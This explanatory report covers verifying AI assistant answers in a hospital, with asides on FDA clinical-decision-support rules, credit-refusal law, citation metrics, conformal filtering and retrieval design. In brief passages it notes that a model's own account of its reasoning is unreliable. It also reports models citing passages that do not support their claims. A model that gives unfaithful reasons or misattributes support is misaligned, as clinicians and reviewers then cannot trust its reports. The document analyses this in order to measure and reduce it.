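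Tests can show that a model has a capability, but failing to elicit a capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A narrow application seldom needs this proof, because its builder can restrict what the system is able to do. If the assistant has no connection to the prescribing system, it can't prescribe, however capable its model is. Such restrictions don't help if a developer trained the model on patient records, and the hospital would then want proof that no question can extract those records. Tests can't provide that proof, and internal analysis can't yet either. Barez and colleagues point out that failing to find a mechanism in a replacement model doesn't show that the original model lacks it.

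Every application that accepts free text will receive inputs unlike those it was tested on. For these inputs, checking a source provides evidence about one answer rather than a guarantee about all of them. That evidence is enough if a qualified person reads the answer before acting on it, but not if another program acts on it automatically.

Barez and colleagues would generally let developers release systems that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds without fully understanding the model, except in special cases such as high-stakes domains. They also leave open whether anyone would need to understand the internals of a system whose safety could be guaranteed in another way. Even within a high-stakes domain such as medicine, a question about insulin carries a very different risk from one about visiting hours, so it makes more sense to judge each use than a whole sector.

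### What the FDA expects clinicians to be able to review

American law already contains a version of the nurse's check. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
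2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, including nurses, with recommendations instead of replacing their judgement.
4. It enables them to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails a condition is not illegal, but the FDA may require its maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling it.

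The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To support independent review, it recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and patients, and required inputs. They should also describe in plain language how the software reaches recommendations in general, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. Each recommendation should come with the relevant facts about the patient and a warning if expected information is missing. Clinicians should be able to identify, open and understand the sources, with the most relevant details first to avoid overwhelming them. For drug interactions, the FDA suggests a direct link to a current source such as DailyMed, an official collection of drug labels.

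Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail this takes. Both are programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program passes because it provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program fails because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches. So citing "clinical studies" is not enough, even if the studies exist and support the ranking.

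The FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's details to a guideline's criteria, but it doesn't ask for an account of a network's activations. It rejects a program that suggests follow-up after mammograms partly because clinicians can't see which variables most influenced the suggestions. A citation can't show what influenced a language model's suggestion, and the model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable. The hospital could avoid this problem by having ordinary code compare the patient's age, 80, with the guideline's limit, 75, and display the comparison.

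How the FDA will treat language models is still unclear. Covington, a law firm, notes that the agency's guidance doesn't address medical chatbots for clinicians. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* warns that developers should consider whether clinicians can access a model's training data, since they may need it to review a recommendation. Retrieval helps when an answer is based on documents the clinician can open, but not when the model adds something it learned in training.

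Time-critical uses fail the independent-review condition. The FDA reasons that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation. It also says that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. Software that predicts a patient's general risk of future heart problems may avoid regulation, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours may not. Similarly, a program that warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin may avoid regulation, but one that looks for digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device. An insulin calculator for patients is also a device, both because it is time-critical and because its users are not professionals.

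The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded urgent uses under the condition about recommendations. The revision of 6 January 2026 moved this limit to the condition about independent review, but National Law Review noticed that it kept the old wording in at least one place. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to correct leftover wording. Covington complains that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* points out that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. Newer research on over-reliance exists, but the FDA's argument about time doesn't depend on it, because a clinician who must act before she can open the source can't use it to catch an error.

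The nurse's question about a kidney test is not urgent in this sense, because the test is at least days away. Giving her one answer instead of a list of options also matters little. Since January 2026, the FDA has said it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

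### When a person is entitled to reasons

Applicants want to know why a lender turned them down. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she needed much more, including the formula, her value for each factor and a year of scores calculated by the same rule.

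The CJEU took a different approach, which it summarised in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them to what extent different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. By the same reasoning, a lender couldn't satisfy the court by publishing a language model's billions of weights. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

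This right covers decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It wouldn't normally cover the hospital's assistant, which gives information to a nurse who then decides what to do.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under an official interpretation quoted in Covington's *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023), these must be the actual reasons, even if the applicant can't see why a factor such as the age of a car matters.

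The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rule, applied it to AI in a circular that told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, but the statute, the regulation and the official interpretations did not change, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with whether lenders that use AI may rely on a standard checklist of reasons. It is not on NCLC's list of withdrawn documents, but the CFPB now marks it as archived, so its standing is uncertain.

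The CFPB has since narrowed other protections. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect in July 2026, including the end of liability for policies that appear neutral but have discriminatory effects. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association have challenged the changes in court. None of the three changes concerns refusal notices, so lenders still owe applicants the actual reasons for a refusal, though NCLC reports that the CFPB is leaving much of the enforcement to others.

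A true reason for a decision may still be a bad one. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. A lender could cite an applicant's rent record accurately and still treat her unfairly by using it.

### A decision procedure for three uses

Someone who has to approve a system can ask five questions about each proposed use:

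1. Does the system report what sources contain, or does it decide something about a person? If it decides, the person may be entitled to the actual reasons, and a supporting source can't supply them. The builder should use a rule or model that people can read.
2. Can a source show that the answer is right and leaves out nothing important? If not, the builder should narrow the answer or add another way to look for omissions.
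3. Will a qualified person have time to check the source before acting? If not, the system needs strong evidence from trials of the urgent use itself, and possibly regulatory approval.
4. Could the system cause harm that nobody would notice by checking its answers? The builder should remove whatever access makes this possible. If the danger remains and nobody can rule it out by other means, the use needs internal analysis. Where researchers can't yet provide that, the system should not go into use.
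5. Do tests on realistic questions show an error rate that is acceptable given the harm an error could do? Sources don't remove the need for these tests, since a reader may miss an error.

A nurse looking up a routine dose needs to know what the guideline or drug label contains, and she is trained to read it. The main danger is that the answer omits an exception for age, weight or kidney function. The assistant should show the whole dosing section with its date and list any missing patient details. If the dose depends on weight, ordinary code should do the multiplication. With these precautions and good results in testing, checkable sources are enough for routine doses. During a resuscitation, nobody has time to read the section, so the team instead needs a dosing chart or calculator that the hospital has tested in advance.

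**Summarising case law.** Checkable sources are enough to verify what a summary says about each case, but not to show that the summary is complete. A lawyer can open a cited judgment and check whether the court held what the summary says it did. She usually has time, and mistakes in commercial legal tools give her good reason to check. But the cited judgments can't prove that no other court has decided otherwise. A later court may also have overruled a case that the summary describes accurately. She needs a separate search and a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each case. An internal explanation of the model might show why it chose these cases, but not whether a contrary one exists.

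**Refusing a loan.** A loan refusal fails at the first question if a language model makes the decision. The lender could instead use the model to find figures in the applicant's documents, with a link to each page, and let a readable scorecard decide. Imagine a lender that approves applicants with at least 60 points. Everyone starts with 60, gains 2 for each year in their current job, loses 15 for a missed payment in the past year, and loses 1 for each percentage point by which debt payments exceed 30% of income. An applicant with four years in her job, one missed payment and debt payments of 36% scores:

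60 + (2 × 4) − 15 − 6 = 47

Without the missed payment, she would have scored 62 and received the loan. Reducing her debt payments to 30% would have raised her score only to 53. The lender can tell her the reasons it actually used and what would have changed the result. She can check the figures against her bank statements and challenge the missed payment if the model misread the page.

A lender could also change one figure in a language model's input to see whether the decision changes. Like input attribution, this would show which facts mattered but not what principle the model applied. Rewording the application might also change the decision. Until researchers can explain such decisions reliably, the lender should make them with the scorecard. It must still test whether the scorecard treats people fairly, because a rule can be unfair even if everyone can read it.

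## Defining a supported answer and measuring support

Checkable sources can be enough for routine doses, but only if they support the assistant's answers. The hospital therefore needs a definition of support that two nurses checking the same answer would usually apply the same way. It also needs to measure how often the assistant's answers meet that definition.

### What it means for a source to support a claim

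Much later work builds on a definition by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement attributable to identified sources if the system supplies passages with it and a typical reader would agree that "according to these passages, the statement holds". The reader doesn't have to believe the passages. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality and the statement's truth to other measures.

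The reader must also know what the statement means in context. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "He was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, and the reader tests this fuller version. Similarly, the assistant's "Repeat it within two weeks" becomes "Repeat the kidney function test within two weeks of increasing the dose of drug A".

How much inference to allow is a matter of judgement. In one of the paper's examples, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to be checked is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. To verify this, the reader has to add the numbers and know that these three films make up the trilogy. A hospital could tell its checkers to accept arithmetic but not to fill gaps from their own knowledge of a drug.

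A sentence can also contain several claims. A guideline might support only the first half of "Repeat the kidney test within two weeks, and stop drug A if potassium rises." In *WebCiteS* (2024), a study of summaries of Chinese web searches, one model splits each sentence into smaller claims and another checks each claim against the sources. The split must preserve conditions. "In patients over 75, repeat the test within one week" is a single claim, because the guideline doesn't support repeating the test within one week for everyone.

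### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned this idea into two scores for a benchmark called ALCE. They treat each sentence as one statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support:

recall of a statement = 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together support it; otherwise 0

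Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation is irrelevant if its passage can't support the statement alone and the other citations support the statement without it.

precision of a citation = 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

Suppose the assistant gives the nurse this answer, based on invented passages:

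1. "Repeat the kidney function test within two weeks of the dose increase." This cites passage A, which says the same.
2. "With a filtration rate of 45, the daily dose should not exceed 20 mg." This cites passage B, which sets that limit for moderate kidney impairment, and passage C, which defines moderate impairment as a filtration rate of 30 to 59.
3. "Patients can take drug A with ibuprofen." This cites passage D, which says only to take drug A with food.
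4. "Any nausea usually passes within a few days." This cites nothing.

The citations fully support two of the answer's four statements, those about the kidney test and the dose limit, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Passage A counts toward precision because it supports its statement alone. B and C both count because neither fully supports their shared statement without the other. D does not count, so three of the four citations do, and precision is 75%.

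Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can penalise a passage that supports part of a statement. Suppose the assistant also cites passage E for the dose limit, and E repeats the definition in C. The statement would still be supported if either C or E were removed, and neither is enough alone, so the rule labels both irrelevant. This harmless extra citation reduces precision from 3/4 to 2/5. A builder who sees precision fall should read some of the citations before concluding that the assistant has become worse at citing.

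### Supported, true and complete

If passage A is out of date and the current guideline says one week, the statement about the kidney test is false, but passage A still supports it and both scores stay the same. The scores also stay the same if passage A is current but the answer omits the exception for an 80-year-old patient. The uncited statement about nausea may well be true. Its recall of 0 means only that the assistant has given no evidence for it.

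Deleting the statements about ibuprofen and nausea would raise both scores to 100% without telling the nurse anything new. Gao and colleagues took this to an extreme with a program that answered every question with the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage and cited that passage. It scored 98.7% on both recall and precision, but its answers contained only 18.9% of the facts the questions called for, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. The hospital therefore needs a separate test of completeness. For example, its pharmacists could list the points a safe answer to each test question must include and count how many the assistant mentions.

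Support can also become impossible to confirm when a source changes. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, a proposed standard for records of AI answers, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) point out that a system can cite exactly the right passage in a document that someone later overwrites. The hospital should therefore keep the version of each protocol that the assistant cited.

### Checking support with another model

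Staff can't check every answer by hand during testing, so builders use models to check whether the sources support the answers. An entailment model is usually fairly small and trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether one supports the other. It reads a passage and a claim and outputs a score for how well the passage supports the claim. A judge model is typically a general language model that is given the same two texts and instructed to decide whether the passage supports the claim.

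ALCE uses an entailment model to judge citations. The model agreed with human judges on 85.1% of decisions about citation recall and 77.6% of those about citation precision. When it labeled a citation irrelevant, the human judges agreed only 66.1% of the time.

The scores became less trustworthy when Gao and colleagues used them to choose answers. The researchers had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, this raised recall by 8.6 percentage points when measured by the entailment model but by only 4.6 when judged by people. A builder who uses a checker to select or improve answers should measure the result with a different checker.

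In 2024, automatic checking was still fairly weak. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven collections of human judgements, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Even a GPT-3.5 model trained further on this task reached a macro-F1 of only about 80%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Macro-F1 averages performance on the two kinds of claim, counting both missed cases and false alarms.

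Li and colleagues also examined more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made without this training. In over 66% of them, the model had overlooked a detail or missed an inference that a person would draw. Another 26.8% arose because the human judges had seen a whole web page while the model had seen only an extract. In those cases the model may have judged its extract correctly.

When most claims are supported, most of the warnings from a checker that is 80% accurate can be false alarms. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 lack support, and the checker correctly classifies 80% of both the supported and the unsupported claims. It flags 40 unsupported claims and 190 supported ones, so more than four in five of its warnings are false alarms. Of the 770 claims it passes, 10 lack support. The share of supported claims therefore rises from 95% of all claims to 98.7% of those that pass,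 but a nurse who sees so many false alarms might soon ignore the checker's warnings.

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) object to judging citations only by whether the cited passage entails the statement. A science-fiction script might correctly explain inertia, but a physics book would be a better source, and a yes-or-no check of the script alone can't show that. Similarly, a national guideline might support the assistant's answer even though the hospital's own protocol should take priority. A yes-or-no check also gives a partly supportive citation a score of zero, although it may still help the reader. Some sentences need no citation, such as one that repeats the question or says that the documents contain no answer.

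Xu and colleagues had people rate the citations in 1,200 answers from 1 to 5, then compared automatic scores with the ratings of individual statements in 1,000 of those answers. Recall scores from an entailment model correlated with the human ratings at 0.41, where 1 would be perfect. Their method, which gives a judge model the question, the whole answer and all the retrieved passages, reached 0.73. The best older metric run with the same judge model reached 0.61, so the wider context seems to help. The comparison somewhat favours their method because the same team wrote the raters' instructions.

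### Whether a checker works on new documents

A checker's score on a public benchmark would be more useful if it predicted how well the checker would perform on the hospital's guidelines. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested this kind of transfer with eight automatic scorers. Some measured only how similar the claim and passage were, by comparing words or vectors. Others were entailment models or MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents. The main test used 1,610 human judgements from four of the collections in AttributionBench.

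They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect checker 1. To pass, a scorer had to come close to the best of the eight on every collection, within the best one's margin of error. None did. These are the results for three of the scorers, and for Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge model:

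| Collection | Entailment model | BERTScore (similarity) | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (experts' questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on short claims but hardly better than guessing on LFQA. The same model came first on another collection of long answers, scoring 0.80, so answer length alone doesn't explain its poor result on LFQA. The other collection had much shorter evidence, which may have helped, but Ding and colleagues could not isolate the cause.

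Choosing a scorer by its average performance on other collections also worked badly. When Ding and colleagues picked the best scorer on three collections and applied it to the fourth, it fell short of the best available scorer by 0.172 on average. Using MiniCheck on every collection fell short by only 0.044.

Claude Opus 4.8 never fell close to chance, but it cost about 100 times as much to run and could give different scores to the same claim. It also returned no usable score for 72 of the 480 sampled claims. If those were the hard claims, the table overstates its performance. Scoring each missing result as 0.5 lowers its results to between 0.71 and 0.89.

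Having a second model label the same claims may add less than it seems to. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 claims. Their agreement with each other was 0.83, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the human labels was only about 0.47. Both models could be making the same mistakes. Some of the human labels could also be poor, since the data come from AttributionBench, whose human labellers sometimes saw more of the source than the models did.

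Newer judge models may do better, but the hospital can't learn how much better from someone else's benchmark. Ding and colleagues recommend comparing several checkers on a representative, human-labelled sample of one's own data. For the hospital, that means having nurses or pharmacists label a few hundred claims from the assistant's real answers, using the same passages the checker sees.

### Turning a score into a decision

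A checker gives each claim a score, and the hospital must decide which scores are high enough for the assistant to show the claim. If the scores were accurate probabilities, this would be a matter of weighing costs. Suppose that showing an unsupported claim does nine times as much harm as showing a supported one does good. If p is the probability of support, a claim is worth showing only if:

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 9, which means p > 0.9

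The assistant would remove every claim that scored 0.9 or less, and abstain if nothing remained.

Tests need to reward a model for declining to answer when its documents don't contain the answer. DeCLaRe Lab's *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* gives the example of a model that receives three passages about Barack Obama and a question about where he was born. The passages mention his birth date, his mother and a move to Indonesia, but not his birthplace. The model answers "Hawaii" and cites the passage with the date. The answer is true, but the model should have declined because the passages don't support it. DeCLaRe Lab therefore adds a score for whether a model can identify which questions are answerable from its documents. Under ALCE's rule, a sentence that declines to answer and cites nothing would have a recall of 0.

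The cost calculation has a practical problem, because a checker's 0.9 may not mean that nine in ten such claims have support. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, avoids this by using only the order of the scores. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used it to remove doubtful claims from a language model's answers. A version for the hospital would work like this:

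1. Collect n questions typical of real use. Generate an answer to each, split it into claims and score every claim.
2. Have people mark each claim as supported or unsupported.
3. For each answer, record the highest score that any unsupported claim received. If an answer has no unsupported claims, record a value below every possible score.
4. Put the n recorded scores in order, from lowest to highest. The threshold is the one in position k, which is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here α is the acceptable error rate.
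5. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above the threshold.

Suppose the hospital uses nine questions and accepts an error rate of 20%. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the recorded scores are 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60 and 0.85, the threshold is 0.60. Now suppose the checker gives the nurse's four statements these scores:

- kidney test: 0.93
- dose limit: 0.71
- ibuprofen: 0.55
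- nausea: 0.30

The assistant keeps the kidney test and the dose limit, which are the two supported statements. With an error rate of 10%, k is 9 and the threshold rises to 0.85, so the assistant also removes the dose limit. With an error rate of 5%, k is 10, but there are only nine recorded scores, so the assistant would have to remove every statement until the hospital had labelled answers to at least 19 questions.

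In return, the method guarantees a probability of at least 1 − α that every claim left in a new answer has support. The proof starts by ranking the new answer's highest unsupported score with the n recorded scores, from lowest to highest. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, that score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions. In the first k positions it is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every unsupported claim. This happens with probability k ÷ (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

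### What the guarantee covers

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a 90% target refers to the probability that the whole filtered answer has support, not the share of claims in each answer that do. This probability is an average over all questions, so, like the assistant's overall accuracy, it can be high even when results for patients over 75 are poor.

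The guarantee also depends on the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto let experts, paid workers or even a program decide what counts as support, and the guarantee then applies to support as that judge defines it. If the pharmacists overlook an error in the calibration answers, the threshold may be too low to remove similar errors later.

Finally, the new questions and answers must resemble the ones used for calibration. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's answers. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. When they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, the share fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the share, but the resulting stricter threshold left many more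 answers empty. The hospital would need to recalibrate whenever the vendor changed the model, and probably whenever nurses started asking different kinds of questions.

Retrieval can break the assumption too. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), Geissler, Carella and colleagues applied the conformal method to retrieved passages, keeping those likely to come from the correct source. This improved answers by up to 6% on some datasets, but they caution that the statistical guarantee depends on how the retriever works and doesn't hold in general.

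### The cost in lost answers

Mohri and Hashimoto reported that filtering GPT-4's short biographies raised the share that were fully correct from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. Recent tests with retrieval show that filtering to a stricter target can remove many of the claims.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested systems that could search up to three times before answering. For each combination of model and question set, they used 60 questions, repeatedly splitting them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last column, calculated from the two before it, includes the blank answers:

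| Target | Claims kept | Questions still answered | Fully supported, of those answered | Fully supported, counting blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| 80% | 63% | 79% | 78% | 83% |
| 90% | 36% | 51% | 85% | 92% |
| 95% | 11% | 17% | 89% | 98% |

The method counts a blank answer as supported because it contains no unsupported claim. At the 95% target, the system meets its guarantee mainly by giving five in six users a blank answer. The answers it does give are fully supported only 89% of the time, so a hospital that advertised the assistant as "95% reliable" would mislead its nurses. The share of questions answered varied a lot between question sets and models, reaching 60% at the 95% target in the best case. GPT-6 Luna also labelled its own claims in this experiment, so the figures measure support as judged by the model itself.

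The scoring method probably accounts for some of the loss. For each retrieved passage, Rehman and Yeh multiply its similarity to the claim by its similarity to the search query, then take the highest product as the claim's score. On this measure, "within one week" may be very close to "within two weeks". If wrong claims score nearly as high as right ones, a threshold high enough to remove the wrong claims will also remove right ones.

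A larger scorer won't necessarily fix this. In Chen and colleagues' tests on biographies, a small entailment model did about as well as a language model with less than a hundredth of the computation. Every scorer they compared kept few true claims at the strictest targets.

Filtering can also make an answer worse. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the original method treats an answer as factual if each of its claims is factual. For example, the assistant might correctly tell the nurse to repeat the kidney test within two weeks, or within one week if the patient is over 75. If the exception scores below the threshold, the filter deletes it. The remaining claim has full support, but a nurse with an 80-year-old patient could now repeat the test up to a week too late. The hospital could prevent this by treating a rule and its exceptions as a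 single claim, and by showing the whole guideline passage whenever the filter removes something.

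## Choosing the sources and retrieving the right passages

An answer can be wrong even when its source fully supports it, because the source may be last year's protocol or the retrieved passage may leave out the exception for patients over 75. So the hospital must choose the right documents, keep them current and make sure the search finds the relevant passages.

### Which documents go in, and who keeps them current

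*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds for whom. Without documents, the models answered between 51.5% and 92.7% correctly. In 86% of the failures, the model answered correctly once Epstein supplied the clause containing the rule. Epstein could trace the origin of 153 of the 571 wrong answers from the first round of tests. Of these, 66% were superseded Australian rules, 22% were rules from other countries and 12% matched no rule.

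The hospital's corpus should therefore contain the documents that have authority on its wards, and little else. Even an excellent foreign guideline may give the nurse the wrong dose. For each question, Epstein recorded the source's address, the date of access, the date the rule took effect and the exact sentence supporting the answer. A program then fetched each source again and checked that the sentence was still there. The hospital could keep the same record for each document, along with the country where the document applies and the name of the person responsible for it.

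That person matters because a program that rereads a document can't detect that someone has published a newer one elsewhere. One of Epstein's benchmark questions asked how long an Aboriginal teenager should receive preventive treatment after rheumatic fever without heart disease. Epstein took the answer, ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had reduced the ten years to five in 2020. The benchmark marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule until Epstein corrected the answer.

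When a protocol changes, the hospital should also delete whatever its software derived from the old text, including passages, summaries and vectors, and rebuild it from the new text. In *When Evidence Changes* (2026), researchers doubled the strength of one medication order for each of 13 patients. Systems that reread the record adopted the new strength for all 13. Systems that relied on their earlier notes adopted it for none, and still listed the old strength for eight. However, the systems that reread the record sometimes left out the patient's other medicines.

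### Splitting documents into passages

Most systems search passages rather than whole documents. The simplest program cuts the text every few hundred words, wherever that falls. It might cut between the two invented sentences about the kidney test. The later passage would then begin "In patients over 75, repeat it within one week", without saying what "it" is, and a search for kidney tests could easily miss that passage.

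Splitting a document at its headings usually keeps a rule with its exceptions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system on four American guidelines about heart disease and diabetes. Their program followed each guideline's table of contents and saved every section separately, with a summary of about 250 characters. A model turned the figures and tables into text so that the system could read them. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept tables whole where they could. If a table was too long, they split it and repeated the column headings in every piece, since a row of numbers means little without them.

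Short passages match precise questions well but can leave out conditions stated in the surrounding text. Long passages keep those conditions but are harder to match because they cover several subjects. A builder can get some of both advantages by searching short passages and then giving the model the whole section that contains each match.

### Searching the corpus

BM25 is the standard form of keyword search. It gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. With the settings Zhang and colleagues used, the score is:

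score = Σ rarity of the word × 2.5f ÷ (f + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75L))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. In a passage of average length, a word adds its rarity × 1 to the score if it appears once, × 1.43 if it appears twice and × 2.17 if it appears ten times. Repeating a word therefore adds little to the score, and a rare word such as a drug's name counts for more than "patient". BM25 is good at finding exact names and codes. But if the nurse types "kidney test" and the guideline has "renal function", BM25 can't match the two phrases because they share no words.

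Vector search can match them, because it compares the meanings of the texts. It usually ranks passages by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The program multiplies matching numbers in the question's vector and the passage's vector, adds the products and divides by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. Passages about two similar drugs may have nearly the same vector, which makes them hard to distinguish this way, so many systems also use keyword search.

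A language model can also do the searching. Zhang and colleagues gave a model the section summaries and let it choose which sections to open. This requires an extra model call for each question.

Builders compare search methods by recall at k:

recall at k = relevant passages among the first k results ÷ all relevant passages in the corpus

If the nurse's question needs two passages and the first five results include one of them, recall at 5 is 50%. Zhang and colleagues had a model write 222 questions, each from a single section, and counted only that section as relevant. Average recall at k is then simply the share of questions for which the search found the right section:

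| Search method | Sections returned | Right section found |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 3 | 63.5% |
| BM25 | 10 | 80.6% |
| Vectors | 3 | 69.4% |
| Vectors | 10 | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash, reading summaries | 3.3 on average | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reading summaries | 4.2 on average | 91.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading summaries | 3.9 on average | 93.2% |

A good model found the right section more often when it picked four sections than vector search did when it returned ten. The test may somewhat favour picking sections by their summaries, because the same small model wrote both the questions and the summaries. The test also covered only four guidelines. A hospital with thousands of documents would have too many summaries for a model to read at once, so it would need to narrow the list first.

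### Reranking, and how much text to pass on

A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates. It can use details that vector search misses, because vector search relies on passage vectors computed before the question was asked. It is slower, so a builder might use a fast search to find 50 candidates and a reranker to choose the best five. The reranker can't recover a passage that the fast search missed, so measuring recall at 50 before reranking and recall at 5 after it shows which step needs work.

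Giving the model more text raises recall, but with diminishing returns. Joren and colleagues found that increasing the limit from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens modestly raised how often the text contained enough information to answer the question, and increasing it to 10,000 made almost no further difference. More text can also make the model's task harder. In *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), GPT-4o and Claude Opus became less accurate when four related documents were added to the one that each question was about, but they also copied fewer errors when the main document was false.

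If the relevant protocol is only a few pages long, the assistant can supply all of it to avoid losing an exception. A test in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) suggests that this can help with longer texts too. Its 800 questions concerned texts in which later statements replaced earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75% correctly when given the full text, while a system that retrieved ten pieces of the text answered 36% correctly. The retrieval system found every statement it needed for 496 questions, but answered only 262 of those correctly. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two systems differed in other ways.

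Full texts take more computation to process, and a model can still miss a sentence in a long document. The hospital could reasonably supply short protocols whole and long guidelines by section.

### How losses compound

Suppose, purely for illustration, that nurses ask the assistant 1,000 questions and each step works fairly well:

1. The search finds the right passage for 90% of the questions, which leaves 900.
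2. The model reads the passage correctly in 90% of those cases, which leaves 810.
3. The model cites the right passage for 80% of those answers, which leaves 648.

So fewer than two thirds of the questions get a correct answer that the nurse can confirm from its citation, even though every step succeeds at least 80% of the time. Perfect retrieval would raise the total to 720, but improving citation from 80% to 90% would raise it to 729, so the builder should measure every step before spending money on a better search. If each question needed two passages and the search found each passage 90% of the time, independently of the other, it would find both only 81% of the time, and the total would fall to 583.

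A model can misread a passage even when the passage is short and correct. One of Epstein's questions depended on a clause containing the words "unless there are exceptional circumstances". Thirteen of the 28 models had this clause and still answered that no exception applied. This kind of error is a concern for a nurse with an 80-year-old patient.

### When the corpus has no answer

Suppose the nurse asks whether her patient can take drug A with a herbal remedy that none of the hospital's documents mention. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a vector search always returns its k nearest passages, even if the corpus doesn't contain the answer. The model then receives several paragraphs about drug A and may fill the gap with what it learned in training. The nurse can recognise this failure when the cited passages discuss drug A but never mention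 the remedy.

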